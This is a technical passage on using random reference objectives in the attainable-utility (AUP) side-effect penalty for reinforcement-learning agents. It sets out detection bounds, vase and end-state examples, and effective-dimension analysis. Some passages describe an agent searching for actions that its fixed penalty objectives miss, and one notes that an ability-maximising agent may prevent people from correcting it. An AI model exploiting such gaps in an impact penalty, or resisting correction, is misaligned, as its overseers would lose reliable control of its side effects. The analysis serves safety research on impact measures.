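A designer might settle for capturing the main ways in which values vary from state to state. The singular value decomposition of the successor representation gives n perpendicular patterns of value across the states, called singular directions, in order of strength. The strength of each direction is its singular value, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_n, which is the length of the value vector that a matching reward vector of length 1 produces.

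Five sealed rooms with 20 spots each make a simple example. Five singular directions are constant within each room, and at γ = 0.9 their singular values are all 10. The other 95 describe differences between spots in the same room and have singular values of 1. The first five directions are enough to tell which room a spot is in, and only the room matters after the present step.

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a bound on how well k Gaussian objectives recover the d leading directions. They measured error by the sine of the largest angle between the true and recovered sets of directions, so 0 is perfect and 1 means that some direction is missing altogether. With p = k − d surplus objectives, they bounded the expected error by

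√(d/(p − 1)) · σ_(d+1)/σ_d + (e√k/p) · √(σ_(d+1)² + … + σ_n²)/σ_d,

where e is about 2.718.

The first term contains the ratio of σ_(d+1), the strength of the strongest neglected direction, to σ_d, the strength of the weakest direction the designer wants. A wide gap between the two makes this ratio small, and surplus objectives shrink the factor in front of it. The second term adds up all the neglected directions. Each may be weak, but a random reward vector has a component along all of them, and together they can outweigh the leading few.

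For the five rooms with k = 30 and d = 5, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.58, so the bound is 0.63. If γ is 0.99 instead, the leading singular values rise to 100 while the others stay at 1, and the bound drops to 0.06. In a world of 100 states where nothing moves, all the singular values are equal and the bound is 6.3, which is uninformative because a sine cannot exceed 1.

Le Lan and colleagues note that achieving an error of ε takes a surplus of at least 1/ε² objectives. The neglected directions can make the requirement much larger. If the five rooms grow while γ stays at 0.9, the second term is roughly e√(n/k)/10, so reducing it to 0.5 takes about 0.3n objectives, or some 3,000 for 10,000 states. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of states, rather than logarithmically as in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, because dilution has left the leading directions outweighed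 by differences between individual spots.

The published proof also supports a narrower claim than the proposition makes. One of its equalities holds only when k = d. The rest of the argument bounds how far the leading directions lie outside the span (the set of weighted sums) of all k value functions. This limits how much of the main structure the k objectives can miss, but it does not ensure that the d strongest patterns among those k value functions are the right ones. In the motionless world, for example, no direction is stronger than any other, so there are no particular five to recover, even with a huge number of random objectives.

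Le Lan and colleagues tested several kinds of random objective in a standard grid world with four connected rooms. They trained five features to predict the values of varying numbers of objectives, and after 500,000 training steps they compared the span of the features with the leading directions. They did this with two learning methods. Monte Carlo learning fits the total reward that the policy goes on to collect. Temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning, fits the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state, and it leads the features toward a slightly different set of directions.

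Under Monte Carlo learning, random indicator objectives did worst overall. Mutually perpendicular reward vectors did best once there were enough of them, plausibly because independent Gaussian vectors partly repeat one another. Under temporal-difference learning, the plain Gaussian objectives had the highest error at every number tested, and scaling each reward vector to length 1 reduced it. With many objectives, indicators did well and perpendicular vectors again had the lowest error. The ranking of reward distributions therefore depends on how the agent learns their values. The test measured the recovery of directions and did not check whether a penalty built from the same objectives would prevent side effects.

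*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) examines the limit of infinitely many random objectives. In its model, an agent learns features by temporal-difference learning while the weights that turn features into predictions stay fixed at random values. Each learned feature ends up as a random vector with covariance MΣMᵀ, where M is the successor representation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the random rewards.

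For independent rewards with variance 1, this is MMᵀ, which contains the inner product of every pair of visit vectors. These inner products determine every distance |Δ|. In this model, infinitely many independent objectives give exactly the distances that k objectives approximate under the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, so adding more objectives does not remove dilution. Changing Σ changes the distances, as happened above when each room had a single reward.

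Lyle and Rowland also showed that the leading directions of MMᵀ are the best features for predicting the value of an unknown reward function, if every direction of reward is equally likely. When they let the weights change during training in a related setting, the features developed differently than the theory predicted. They also added random objectives to an agent playing Atari games, and it generally performed well in games with rare rewards, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is evidence that random objectives help an agent learn useful features, which is different from measuring its impact.

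### When the agent chooses after the draw

The error rates for a single change assume that someone picks the two states before drawing the objectives. But when an agent is trained with a penalty, the objectives are already fixed, and the agent searches for behaviour that they penalise little. With five objectives, the chance of missing a given change is about 3 in a million, but 1,000 states form 499,500 pairs, so on average about 1.6 pairs go undetected. An agent under enough pressure to reduce its penalty might find one.

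A guarantee for all pairs at once removes this problem, because every distance is then accurate to within the tolerance, whichever pair the agent selects and however much it knows about the objectives. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a textbook, states that the sample size needed for such a guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The table shows numbers of Gaussian objectives sufficient for a 99% chance of success. The middle row uses Rojo and Nguyen's tail bound for averages of absolute values.

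| Guarantee | One pair chosen in advance | All pairs of 1,000 states | All pairs of a billion states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared change accurate to within 50% | 128 | 443 | 1,106 |
| Average absolute change accurate to within 50% | 29 | 101 | 252 |
| Some objective moves by at least a tenth of the typical shift | 2 | 8 | 18 |

AUP needs fewer comparisons than this because it compares each action only with the no-op in the same state. With 1,000 states and three actions besides the no-op, it makes 3,000 comparisons. Five objectives are then enough to detect every change at the same threshold with 99% probability, and 73 keep every average absolute change accurate to within 50%. This also covers actions with uncertain outcomes, for which Δ is the difference between two average visit vectors.

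All these guarantees require the policy used to calculate the values to stay fixed. The agent can behave in any way, since its behaviour only determines which of the listed states it reaches. If it could also change that policy after seeing the objectives, it could create new visit vectors that the guarantees don't cover. A world with n states and A actions has A^n deterministic policies. Extending the same argument to all of them would make the required number of objectives grow in proportion to n, because ln(A^n) = n ln A.

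With fewer than n − 1 objectives, there is some nonzero Δ, with entries adding up to 0, that leaves every objective's value the same. An agent free to produce any such Δ could therefore make a change that affected none of its reference objectives' values. The agent does not have that freedom when optimal values are used, but each objective then has a different policy, so the changes in value are no longer projections of a single Δ.

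## Random objectives when the agent acts optimally

When each objective has its own best policy, as in AUP, a random objective can miss a permanent loss altogether. This almost never happens when the policy is fixed.

### A maximum over visit vectors

From a given starting state, each policy produces one visit vector. Call the set of all these vectors the attainable set of that state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its shape for visits to pairs of state and action, and the same holds for visits to states. The set is the convex hull of the vectors for deterministic policies, meaning those vectors and all their weighted averages. The optimal value for a reward vector r is

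V_r(x) = max m · r,

where m ranges over the attainable set of x. Geometers call this function of r the support function of the set. For an r of length 1, *The excluded volume of two-dimensional convex bodies* (2018) describes it as the distance from the origin to a flat surface that touches the set at right angles to r. Each reference objective therefore amounts to a flat wall resting against the attainable set, and the optimal value gives the wall's position. If an action cuts away a part of the set that the wall does not touch, the wall stays where it was.

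Turner proved that optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward. Turner's thesis credits two more properties to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos: doubling every reward doubles the optimal value, and the optimal value for a sum of two objectives is at most the sum of their optimal values. Together, these two properties make optimal value convex. (The thesis says "concave", but it proves the inequality for convexity.) The values for two objectives give the exact value for any mixture of them when the policy is fixed, but optimal values give only an upper limit. The optimal values for n independent objectives therefore can't simply be added to find the optimal values for the rest.

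The crate world shows the effect on a penalty. Suppose an objective gives a reward of 1 for each step the crate spends in the centre, c for each step in the corner and 0 for each step at the side, with γ = 0.9. From the centre, the robot can wait, for a value of 10, or push the crate into the corner, for a value of 1 + 9c. If the crate starts in the corner, the value is 10c. The table compares the two starting points for a robot that always waits and for one that acts optimally.

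| Reward c in the corner | Change in value, always waiting | Change in optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | −20 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +10 | +1 |
| 3 | +20 | +2 |

The second column follows a straight line. The third bends at c = 1, where the best policy from the centre changes. The optimal value from the centre is piecewise linear and convex, as *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes for the best value over a set of policies. Above c = 1, the best plan wedges the crate in the corner anyway, so the agent saves one step and loses nothing if the crate is already there. In general, if the best plan for an objective would throw something away, the optimal value hardly changes when the agent destroys that thing first.

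### Breaking vases

Suppose a building contains B vases, and the agent can break any vase but cannot repair one. Each reference objective gives every vase a weight and adds that weight to the reward at each step while the vase is intact. The weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently for each objective. Random signs arise whenever a designer draws one reward for the intact vase and another for the broken vase from the same distribution, since either could be higher. Travel takes no time, so the agent can break as many vases as it likes without delay.

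The best plan for an objective keeps every vase with a positive weight and breaks the rest. If the agent breaks a vase with weight w, the optimal value falls by w/(1 − γ) when w is positive and stays the same when w is negative. One objective therefore detects a given breakage with probability 1/2, and k objectives all miss it with probability 1/2^k. The chance that they miss at least one of the B possible breakages is at most B/2^k. To keep that chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

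k ≥ log2(B/δ).

For a 99% chance of detecting every breakage, this gives 17 objectives for 1,000 vases and 27 for a million. Since each vase can be intact or broken, 1,000 vases have 2^1000 possible states, a number with 302 digits. The number of objectives grows only with the logarithm of the number of vases, and so with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of states.

Under a fixed policy of leaving the vases alone, one objective would detect any single breakage, because the value changes whatever the sign of the weight. But an agent could then break two vases whose weights cancel and leave the value unchanged. Optimal values don't have this weakness here, because breaking a vase only removes options and so can never raise an optimal value to offset another loss. If 17 objectives detect each single breakage, they also detect every combination, even one the agent chooses after seeing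 the objectives.

Measuring the losses takes more objectives than detecting them. If all the weights are 1 or −1, the average loss from breaking a vase should be half of 1/(1 − γ), but the measured average depends on how many of the k objectives favour the intact vase. With 17 objectives and 1,000 vases, we should expect about one vase that no more than two objectives favour, and the penalty for breaking it would be at most a quarter of what it should be. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities is far from its expected value. It implies that 98 objectives are enough to keep every vase's measured loss within 50% of its true average with 99% probability.

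The small numbers also depend on each vase being useful for half of all objectives. If keeping a given vase helps with only 1% of objectives, 1,000 vases require 1,146 objectives for the same 99% chance of detection.

So few objectives are enough for the vases also because the agent can keep any number of vases at once. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which a planner chooses one first action from a menu and some actions may be missing. An objective detects a missing action only if no other action leads to the objective's best outcome, so each objective can detect the omission of at most one action. Detecting v possible omissions of single actions therefore takes at least v objectives, however the designer chooses them. In the vase building, the best plan for a typical objective keeps about 500 vases, so a single objective covers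 about 500 possible losses.

### Losing end states

Random rewards are an easy way to model mutually exclusive alternatives. Suppose the agent starts in a hall, can move to any one of many end states in one step, and then stays in that state forever. Each objective gives every end state an independent reward from the same continuous distribution, so the best plan is to go to the end state with the highest reward.

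If an action closes off a fraction p of the end states, an objective misses the loss when its favourite end state is still open, which happens with probability 1 − p. All k objectives miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. A 95% chance of detection therefore takes 5 objectives when the agent loses half the end states, and 299 when it loses 1% of them. (The first figure does not explain why about five objectives sufficed in a small gridworld that Turner and colleagues mention, where the rewards, distances and side effect were different.)

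A loss counts as detected here if an optimal value falls at all, and the drop can be tiny. If m end states have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest reward is m/(m + 1) on average. The table starts with 1,024 end states, for which this average is 0.9990.

| End states left | Chance that one objective detects the loss | Objectives for 95% detection | Average highest reward |
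|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 0.1% | 3,067 | 0.9990 |
| 512 | 50% | 5 | 0.9981 |
| 128 | 87.5% | 2 | 0.9922 |
| 32 | 96.9% | 1 | 0.9697 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.5000 |

Losing half the end states lowers the highest available reward by about 0.001 on average, because the best of the remaining 512 is almost as good as the best of all 1,024. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the first have a total weight of 99, so the optimal value falls by about 0.10 out of a possible 100. A harmless move to a hall with the same exits but its own random reward changes the optimal value by 0.33 on average. Using more objectives would make the estimates of these two averages more precise, but the harmless move would still look about three times as serious as the permanent loss.

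Turner proved that, as γ approaches 1, an action has a larger average shift than another if it leaves available only some of the long-run outcomes that the other does. But the result does not guarantee that the two shifts differ by enough to matter to an agent.

The size of the shift depends heavily on how the designer draws the rewards. Suppose the rewards come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which occasionally produces very high values. The average highest reward among m end states is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, and losing half of the end states lowers this average by about 0.69, however many there are. The optimal value falls by about 69 on average, while the harmless move changes it by 1. An indicator objective for one random end state responds even more sharply. It detects the loss with the same probability p, but when it does, its value drops to zero. The designer can only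 use this objective if they know which states are end states.

Measuring the average loss is also harder than in the fixed-policy case, where the typical error was 0.76/√k of the true average. With uniform rewards and many end states, the typical error is

√(2/p − 1)/√k.

For p = 1/2, the typical error is 1.73/√k, so the same accuracy takes about five times as many objectives as before. For p = 0.01, it is 14/√k. With 30 objectives, the typical error is 32% for the loss of half the end states and 258% for the loss of 1%. The error is larger for the smaller loss because most draws contain no objective that it affects, and the few draws that do contain one overestimate the impact.

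Turner's thesis shows that if rewards come from a continuous distribution, almost every objective has different optimal values in any two different states. A single random objective should therefore detect every change, which seems to contradict the discussion above. The values differ because Turner's rewards also cover the present step, and the best plans take time. For example, breaking an unwanted vase now saves the agent from having to break it later, which changes the value slightly. With a threshold of zero, one objective would be enough, but it would also flag every harmless step, so the designer needs a threshold that lets ordinary movement pass.

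### Changes the agent can undo

The bound for reversible changes, which Turner and colleagues proved in an appendix to their SafeLife paper, suggests where to put that threshold. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can certainly get from state x to state y in m steps. For any objective, one available plan from x is to go to y and then act optimally. The rewards on the way are at least 0, and everything after arrival counts for γ^m as much as it would have from y. Hence

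V(x) ≥ γ^m V(y).

Subtracting V(x) from V(y), and using the fact that no optimal value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), gives

V(y) − V(x) ≤ (1 − γ^m)V(y) ≤ (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ).

If the agent can also get from y to x in m steps, the same argument limits the difference in the other direction. (When the two journeys take different numbers of steps, m is the larger number.)

With γ = 0.99, optimal values run from 0 to 100. If the agent can make a change and undo it within 5 steps each way, the bound is (1 − 0.951)/0.01, or about 4.9. For a change that takes 50 steps to undo, the bound is 39.5. With γ = 0.97, as in the SafeLife experiments, 5 steps allow a shift of up to 14% of the attainable range, compared with 4.9% at γ = 0.99.

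The bound holds for every objective, so it does not depend on how many the designer draws or how they are chosen. If the designer sets the threshold at 4.9, no change that the agent can undo in 5 steps will trigger it. Adding objectives can therefore reduce the number of missed losses without causing false alarms about such changes.

Some permanent losses also fall far below the same threshold of 4.9. Closing half of the 1,024 end states changes the average optimal value by 0.10, and even among the objectives whose optimal value falls, the average drop is only about 0.2. An irreversible action can also have only a small effect on every objective. If two one-way corridors lead to the same room, an agent that enters one can never go back for the other, but from the next step on its prospects are the same as if it had chosen the other. Turner showed that the average shift is at most the range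 of the rewards times the largest overlap-adjusted difference between the two states' visit vectors, which is 1 for the corridors.

The proof requires the agent to return to exactly the same state. If the state includes a clock, or a person who has since left the building, the agent can never return to it, and the bound no longer distinguishes a harmless step from a disastrous one.

### Reading off every objective

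Random objectives can estimate an average over a class, but a designer may instead want to know how much an action changes the optimal value of the objective it affects most. According to *The excluded volume of two-dimensional convex bodies*, the largest gap between the support functions of two convex sets, over vectors of length 1, equals their Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. For reward vectors of length 1, the largest change in optimal value is therefore the Hausdorff distance between the attainable sets before and after the action.

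For the crate at γ = 0.9, the attainable set from the corner is the single point (0, 0, 10). The furthest point from it in the centre's attainable set is (10, 0, 0), so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is √200, or about 14.1. For the push to the side, the Hausdorff distance is √2, or about 1.4. In each case, the optimal value of an objective of length 1 changes by at most this distance.

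This calculation needs the attainable sets, which the designer normally doesn't have. A cruder approach is to choose enough reference objectives that every possible objective is within a distance ε of one of them, and then use the change in value of that reference objective as an estimate. If two reward vectors are at most ε apart, their optimal values in any state differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), because no visit vector is longer than 1/(1 − γ). A change in value is the difference between two optimal values, so this estimate is off by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

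*Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) proves that in d dimensions

(1 + 2/ε)^d

directions are enough for this. To see why, choose directions one at a time, each at a distance of at least ε from all the earlier ones, until no more will fit. Every direction is now within ε of a chosen one. Balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen directions do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Dividing the volume of the large ball by the volume of a small one gives the formula. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the same bound for other ways of measuring length, such as by the largest single reward.

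In the crate world, measuring every change to within 1 at γ = 0.9 requires ε = 0.05, and the formula gives 41³ = 68,921 objectives for three states. For ten states it gives more than 10^16. These are upper limits, but the number of objectives needed does grow exponentially with the number of states. *Optimal non-adaptive approximation of convex bodies by polytopes* (2018) states that the smallest sufficient set of directions grows in proportion to 1/ε^(d−1) as ε shrinks. With ten states, halving ε therefore multiplies the number needed by about 512.

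Combining the measurements works better than relying on the nearest one. *Convergence of algorithms for reconstructing convex bodies and directional measures* studies algorithms that take noisy support-function measurements in k directions and build the flat-sided shape that fits them best. A designer could use this shape to predict the optimal value for any other objective. However, *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010) cites a theorem by Bronshtein which implies that the number of convex sets at least η apart grows exponentially in (1/η)^((d−1)/2). Since k measurements of limited precision have a limited number of possible outcomes, k must grow at nearly the rate of (1/η)^((d−1)/2) to tell these sets apart. Combining measurements can therefore at best roughly halve the exponent if the attainable set could be any convex set.

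The world's transition probabilities determine the attainable set, though, so it can't be just any convex set. That is why n suitable objectives can be enough for exact reconstruction when the designer has Q-values for every action. The designer can work out the transitions, then compute the worst change by planning. The exponential count applies when the designer reads each change directly from a list of reference objectives, as the AUP penalty does, and wants the reading to be right for every objective.

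### An average over possible true objectives

A designer can seek protection on average instead of in the worst case. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* models this as an assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant share one objective but only the human knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over possible objectives and learns nothing more about the true one until the human reveals it at a random time. The assistant's actions do not affect when this happens. After the reveal, the assistant pursues the true objective optimally.

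Before the reveal, the assistant's best policy balances two quantities, the average reward it collects in the meantime and its average optimal value at the moment it learns the objective. Suppose the reveal happens with a fixed probability p at each step. The best policy then maximises a reward of

R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p)) · average of [V_R(s₀) − V_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄ is the average reward function, the average in the second term runs over the possible true objectives R, and s₀ is the state the world would be in if the assistant had followed a chosen baseline policy, such as doing nothing. (If the baseline is uncertain, the formula averages over s₀ as well.)

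This closely resembles the AUP penalty, with p/(1 − p) in place of λ. The weight is 0.0101 for p = 0.01 and 1 for p = 0.5. It shrinks to 0 as p approaches 0, so keeping options open matters most when the human is likely to reveal the objective soon. The paper says that the weight becomes infinite as p approaches 0, which contradicts the formula.

Unlike AUP, the formula has no absolute value, so it rewards the assistant for gaining abilities. The paper warns that an agent that maximises its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it. The model excludes this danger because its reveal comes regardless of what the assistant does. In the paper's two test worlds, an agent trained without the absolute value behaved the same as one trained with it.

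Random reference objectives fit this standard well because they can be used as a sample to estimate the average. Turner used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. With optimal values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average change over k objectives differs from the true average by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2kε²). This bound does not depend on the number of states. A sample of 185 objectives is enough to keep the error below a tenth of the full range with 95% probability.

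The bound also holds for an agent that chooses its actions after the designer draws the objectives. The optimal Q-values for those objectives are already fixed, so the agent can only choose among the available comparisons between an action and the no-op. In the earlier example with 3,000 comparisons, 585 objectives keep the average for every comparison accurate to within a tenth of the range with 95% probability. But at γ = 0.99 a tenth of the range is 10, twice the bound for a change that takes 5 steps to undo. An average this accurate can still completely miss the loss of half the end states.

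Averaging also makes a total loss for a few objectives look small. Suppose an action destroys all the value of one in every thousand possible objectives and doesn't affect the rest. The average change is then 0.1% of the range, and a sample of 20 objectives includes an affected one only 2% of the time. The agent would take this action for a modest task reward, even though the designer would lose everything if their true objective were one of those affected.

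The detection argument does put a ceiling on how many objectives such an action can harm. If a change lowers the optimal value for a fraction q of the distribution, k random objectives all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k, which is at most exp(−qk). With N possible changes, it follows that with probability 1 − δ, any change that affects none of the k objectives harms at most a fraction

ln(N/δ)/k

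of the distribution. For the 3,000 comparisons and a probability of 95%, that is 37% with 30 objectives, and it takes 1,101 objectives to bring it down to 1%. This holds whatever the agent knows about the objectives, but it limits only the share of objectives that lose something. It does not limit how much each of them loses.

All of these figures assume that the true objective comes from the same distribution as the reference objectives. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* acknowledges that designers find this distribution hard to specify. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that the original version of AUP has no formal guarantee on how often violations occur. The adjustable weight in that paper's own method is meant to provide one.

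The tests in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* show how much the distribution matters. They compared an AUP agent that used 20 random reference objectives with an agent that had no penalty. Each agent acted for 10 steps and was then scored as if it would act optimally for a newly revealed objective. In a gridworld where the agent can push a box into a corner, the AUP agent did better for 780 of 1,000 random objectives. In a gridworld where the agent can bump into a person who walks back and forth, it did better for only 493, and its average advantage was 1.22 points.

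Yet when the revealed objective rewarded reaching the goal and penalised the bump, AUP's advantage in the second world was 495 points. Independent random rewards on every state rarely produce anything like a lasting aversion to hurting someone. The average over random objectives was therefore almost useless for judging how much the penalty helped with the designers' intended objective, and in another world a large loss could just as easily be missed.

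## The effective dimension of optimal value functions

A few reference objectives could stand in for thousands if optimal values followed a few common patterns from state to state. Every objective's optimal values would then be a mixture of those patterns, so any change that affected the other objectives would also affect a small set of references. The number of patterns is the effective dimension, which can be 1 or n for the same world, depending on how the designer counts.

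### The exact answer is always n

If the patterns must reproduce every objective's optimal values exactly, no world needs fewer than n of them. As in the ring of rooms, any list of numbers V, one per state, is the optimal value function of some reward function. When outcomes can be uncertain, that reward function is

R(s) = V(s) − γ max E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the maximum runs over actions. Moving the last term to the other side gives the equation that the optimal values for R must satisfy. This equation has only one solution, so V is the optimal value function of R. In the crate world with γ = 0.9, for example, rewards of −0.9 in the centre, 0 at the side and 0.1 in the corner give optimal values of 0, 0 and 1.

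Weighted sums of fewer than n patterns cannot produce every list of n numbers. Choosing objectives at random does not avoid this limit, because *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost any n objectives give a matrix of full rank.

Limiting the size of the rewards doesn't bring the number below n either. With γ = 0.99, any pattern of values up to 1/(1 + γ) in size, about 0.5, comes from some objective with rewards between −1 and 1. Optimal values for such objectives can't exceed 100, so some patterns may be up to 200 times larger than others. A designer can get a number below n only by ignoring small patterns and choosing a distribution of objectives in which the ignored patterns rarely matter.

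### Counting at a tolerance

Draw many objectives from the chosen distribution and put their optimal values in a table with one row per state and one column per objective. The singular value decomposition splits this table into perpendicular directions with strengths σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, as it did for the successor representation. There are three common ways to count the directions that matter:

- The numerical rank at tolerance ε is the number of singular values larger than εσ_1.
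- The 99% rank is the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up 99% of the total.
- The stable rank is (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)/σ_1². If m singular values are equal and the others are 0, the stable rank is m.

These counts concern total squared error. The r strongest directions give the best approximation with r directions, and its total squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. The error in a single entry can still be large. In a table of 1,000 states and 1,000 objectives where every optimal value is 50 except for a single 100, one direction captures all but about a millionth of the sum of the squared values, but is wrong by nearly 50 at the exception. To control errors state by state in *Shift Before You Learn*, Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025) needed an extra condition that limits how far the singular directions concentrate on a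 few states.

### Three different tables

Researchers have described three kinds of table as low-rank, and only one of them bears directly on the number of reference objectives.

One kind of table holds the Q-values for a single objective, with a row for each state and a column for each action. In *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Yang, Zhang and colleagues computed such a table for balancing a pendulum, with 2,500 states and 1,000 actions, and found a 99% rank of 7. They also trained agents on four Atari games and repeatedly sampled 32 states. The resulting tables had 18 columns, and their 99% rank was mostly 3 or less. *ADARL* (2025) cites several later papers with similar findings for common control tasks.

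These results are weak evidence about other objectives, because the table covers only one. The table can also have a low rank simply because a single action makes little difference to the total reward in most states, so the columns are nearly identical. Yang and colleagues introduced their idea with a world of 1,000 states and 100 actions, random rewards and γ = 0.95. If those rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the Q-values cluster around 19 with a spread of about 0.3. Their average then accounts for over 99.9% of the sum of their squares, even though the rewards have no structure.

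Another kind of table is the successor representation, which covers every objective but only one policy. Dubail and colleagues showed that it is not close to low rank. When states are weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run, all n singular values lie between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so none is close to 0.

The number of reference objectives needed depends on the effective dimension of the third kind, the table of optimal values by state and objective. Neither of the other results determines this dimension, because each column of the table has its own best policy.

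### A dominant direction that detects nothing

In an example world of 100 states, the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in one step. With γ = 0.99 and the 100 indicator objectives, the optimal value is 100 in the state that an objective rewards and 0.99 × 100 = 99 in every other state. The table therefore has 100 on the diagonal and 99 elsewhere. It has one eigenvalue of 99 × 100 + 1 = 9,901 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, and these are also its singular values.

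This table has an effective dimension of 1 by all three counts (for the numerical rank, if the tolerance is above about 0.0001), but that doesn't mean one reference objective is enough. The dominant direction is the same in every state, so it cancels when the AUP penalty subtracts the value of doing nothing from the value of acting. Differences between states come entirely from the other 99 directions.

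To count the directions that can register a change, the designer first subtracts each objective's average over the states. This removes the dominant direction and leaves 99 singular values of 1, so the stable rank rises from 1 to 99. But the designer does not need 99 objectives here either, because the agent can undo any move in one step and no move changes an optimal value by more than 1. A relative tolerance does not account for this, because it only compares the directions with one another. The designer also needs a threshold in units of value, such as the bound for reversible changes.

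### A one-way door

Now divide the 100 states into two halves. From the first half, the agent can still go anywhere in one step. Once it enters the second half, it can move freely there but can never return to the first.

The optimal value for an objective that rewards a state in the first half is 99 or 100 before the agent goes through the door and 0 afterwards, while for an objective that rewards a state in the second half it stays at 99 or 100. With the averages subtracted, the table of optimal values has one singular value of about 3,501, 98 equal to 1, and one equal to 0. The direction with the largest singular value separates the two sides of the door. The 50 first-half objectives share this direction, and any one of them is enough to detect the loss of access to the first half. A designer who draws indicator objectives at random has a 50% chance of getting one of these on the first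 draw and a 97% chance of getting at least one in five draws.

This result depends on how the objectives are distributed. If every state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the optimal value is the reward in the present state plus 99 times the highest reachable reward. Going through the door lowers this value by only about 1 on average, for the same reason that losing half the end states had little effect.

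The door still gives the strongest direction, which accounts for about 92% of the squared variation, and the stable rank is 1.09. The remaining 8% is spread evenly over 98 directions, all of which reflect the reward in the present state. The 99% rank is therefore 88, and 87 of those directions concern changes that the agent can undo at once (past the door, this holds only for moves among the states it can still reach).

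### Many independent losses

More irreversible changes can produce more large directions. In the building with B vases and weights of 1 or −1, the optimal value is 1/(1 − γ) times the number of intact vases with weight 1. Every column is therefore a combination of B patterns, one for each vase. A thousand vases have 2^1000 possible states but only 1,000 patterns, so the dimension grows with the number of separate losses rather than the number of states.

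One pattern is stronger than the others. Because breaking a vase never raises an optimal value, all objectives tend to have higher values when more vases are intact. This shared direction accounts for about half of the squared variation, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining B − 1 directions. The table compares the counts for the examples so far, with the averages subtracted.

| World | Objectives | Stable rank | 99% rank |
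|---|---|---|---|
| 100 adjacent states | Indicators | 99 | 99 |
| The same with a one-way door | Indicators | 1.00 | 1 |
| The same with a one-way door | Uniform random rewards | 1.09 | 88 |
| 1,000 vases | Random weights of 1 or −1 | 2.00 | 980 |

The number of objectives needed for detection differs from all of these numbers. For the vases, 17 random objectives detect every breakage with 99% probability, and 17 is far above the stable rank and far below the 99% rank. But those 17 aren't enough to determine how much some other objective would lose. The designer needs 1,000 linearly independent references, one for each pattern, to calculate that loss as a weighted sum of the reference values, whatever weights the other objective has.

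The count also assumes that objectives value each vase separately. An objective could instead reward one exact combination of intact and broken vases. Ten vases allow 1,024 such objectives. Each has a positive optimal value in its own combination and 0 wherever the agent cannot reach that combination. If the combinations and their objectives are listed in the same order, so that breaking a vase always moves the agent down the list, all entries on one side of the table's diagonal are 0. The diagonal entries are positive, so the 1,024 columns are linearly independent, and ten vases can produce 1,024 dimensions instead of ten.

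### The effect of the horizon

A low effective dimension can also come from looking far ahead. Consider a ring of 100 states and a policy that steps left or right with equal probability. The singular directions of its successor representation are waves around the ring, and a wave with j full cycles has the singular value

1/(1 − γ cos(2πj/100)).

With γ = 0.99, the largest is 100, for the constant direction. The next are 84, 56 and 36, each occurring twice, and the smallest is 0.5. The stable rank is about 3.6. Discounting gives the agent a horizon of roughly 100 steps, and a random walk typically drifts about 10 places in that time. Values therefore change slowly around the ring, so a few long waves describe most of their variation.

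A shorter horizon preserves more fine detail. The table gives stable ranks for this random walk. The last column shows them for the optimal values of the indicator objectives when the agent can step either way or stay put.

| γ | Random walk | Random walk, averages subtracted | Optimal values, averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 17.8 |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
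| 0.999 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Optimal values have a lower stable rank because an agent that heads straight for its goal covers more ground than a random walk. At γ = 0.99, the two leading directions act like the two coordinates of a point on a circle, and four directions account for 99% of the variation.

The stable rank stays this low only while the horizon is long compared with the size of the ring. If the ring grows to 10,000 states and γ stays at 0.99, the stable rank rises to about 356 for the random walk and 24 for optimal values. Both then grow in proportion to n.

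Dubail and colleagues exposed a low dimension in another way, by leaving the first few steps out of the successor representation. They analysed a random walk through four rooms joined by narrow passages. If each room is well connected inside, skipping a number of steps proportional to ln n leaves a matrix close to rank 4. This skip is much shorter than the time the walk takes to become independent of its starting room, which is on the order of n ln n steps. They also tested this on reaching goals in a maze with 104 positions. With 40 directions and values learned from data, skipping three steps consistently worked best, and longer skips made the values harder to learn.

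Leaving out the first few steps has some appeal for an impact measure, because many differences that last only a few steps are easy to reverse. But the measure would not single out irreversible changes. An agent can walk back to a room it has left, yet the move still shows up in the four remaining directions.

### The correlation conjecture

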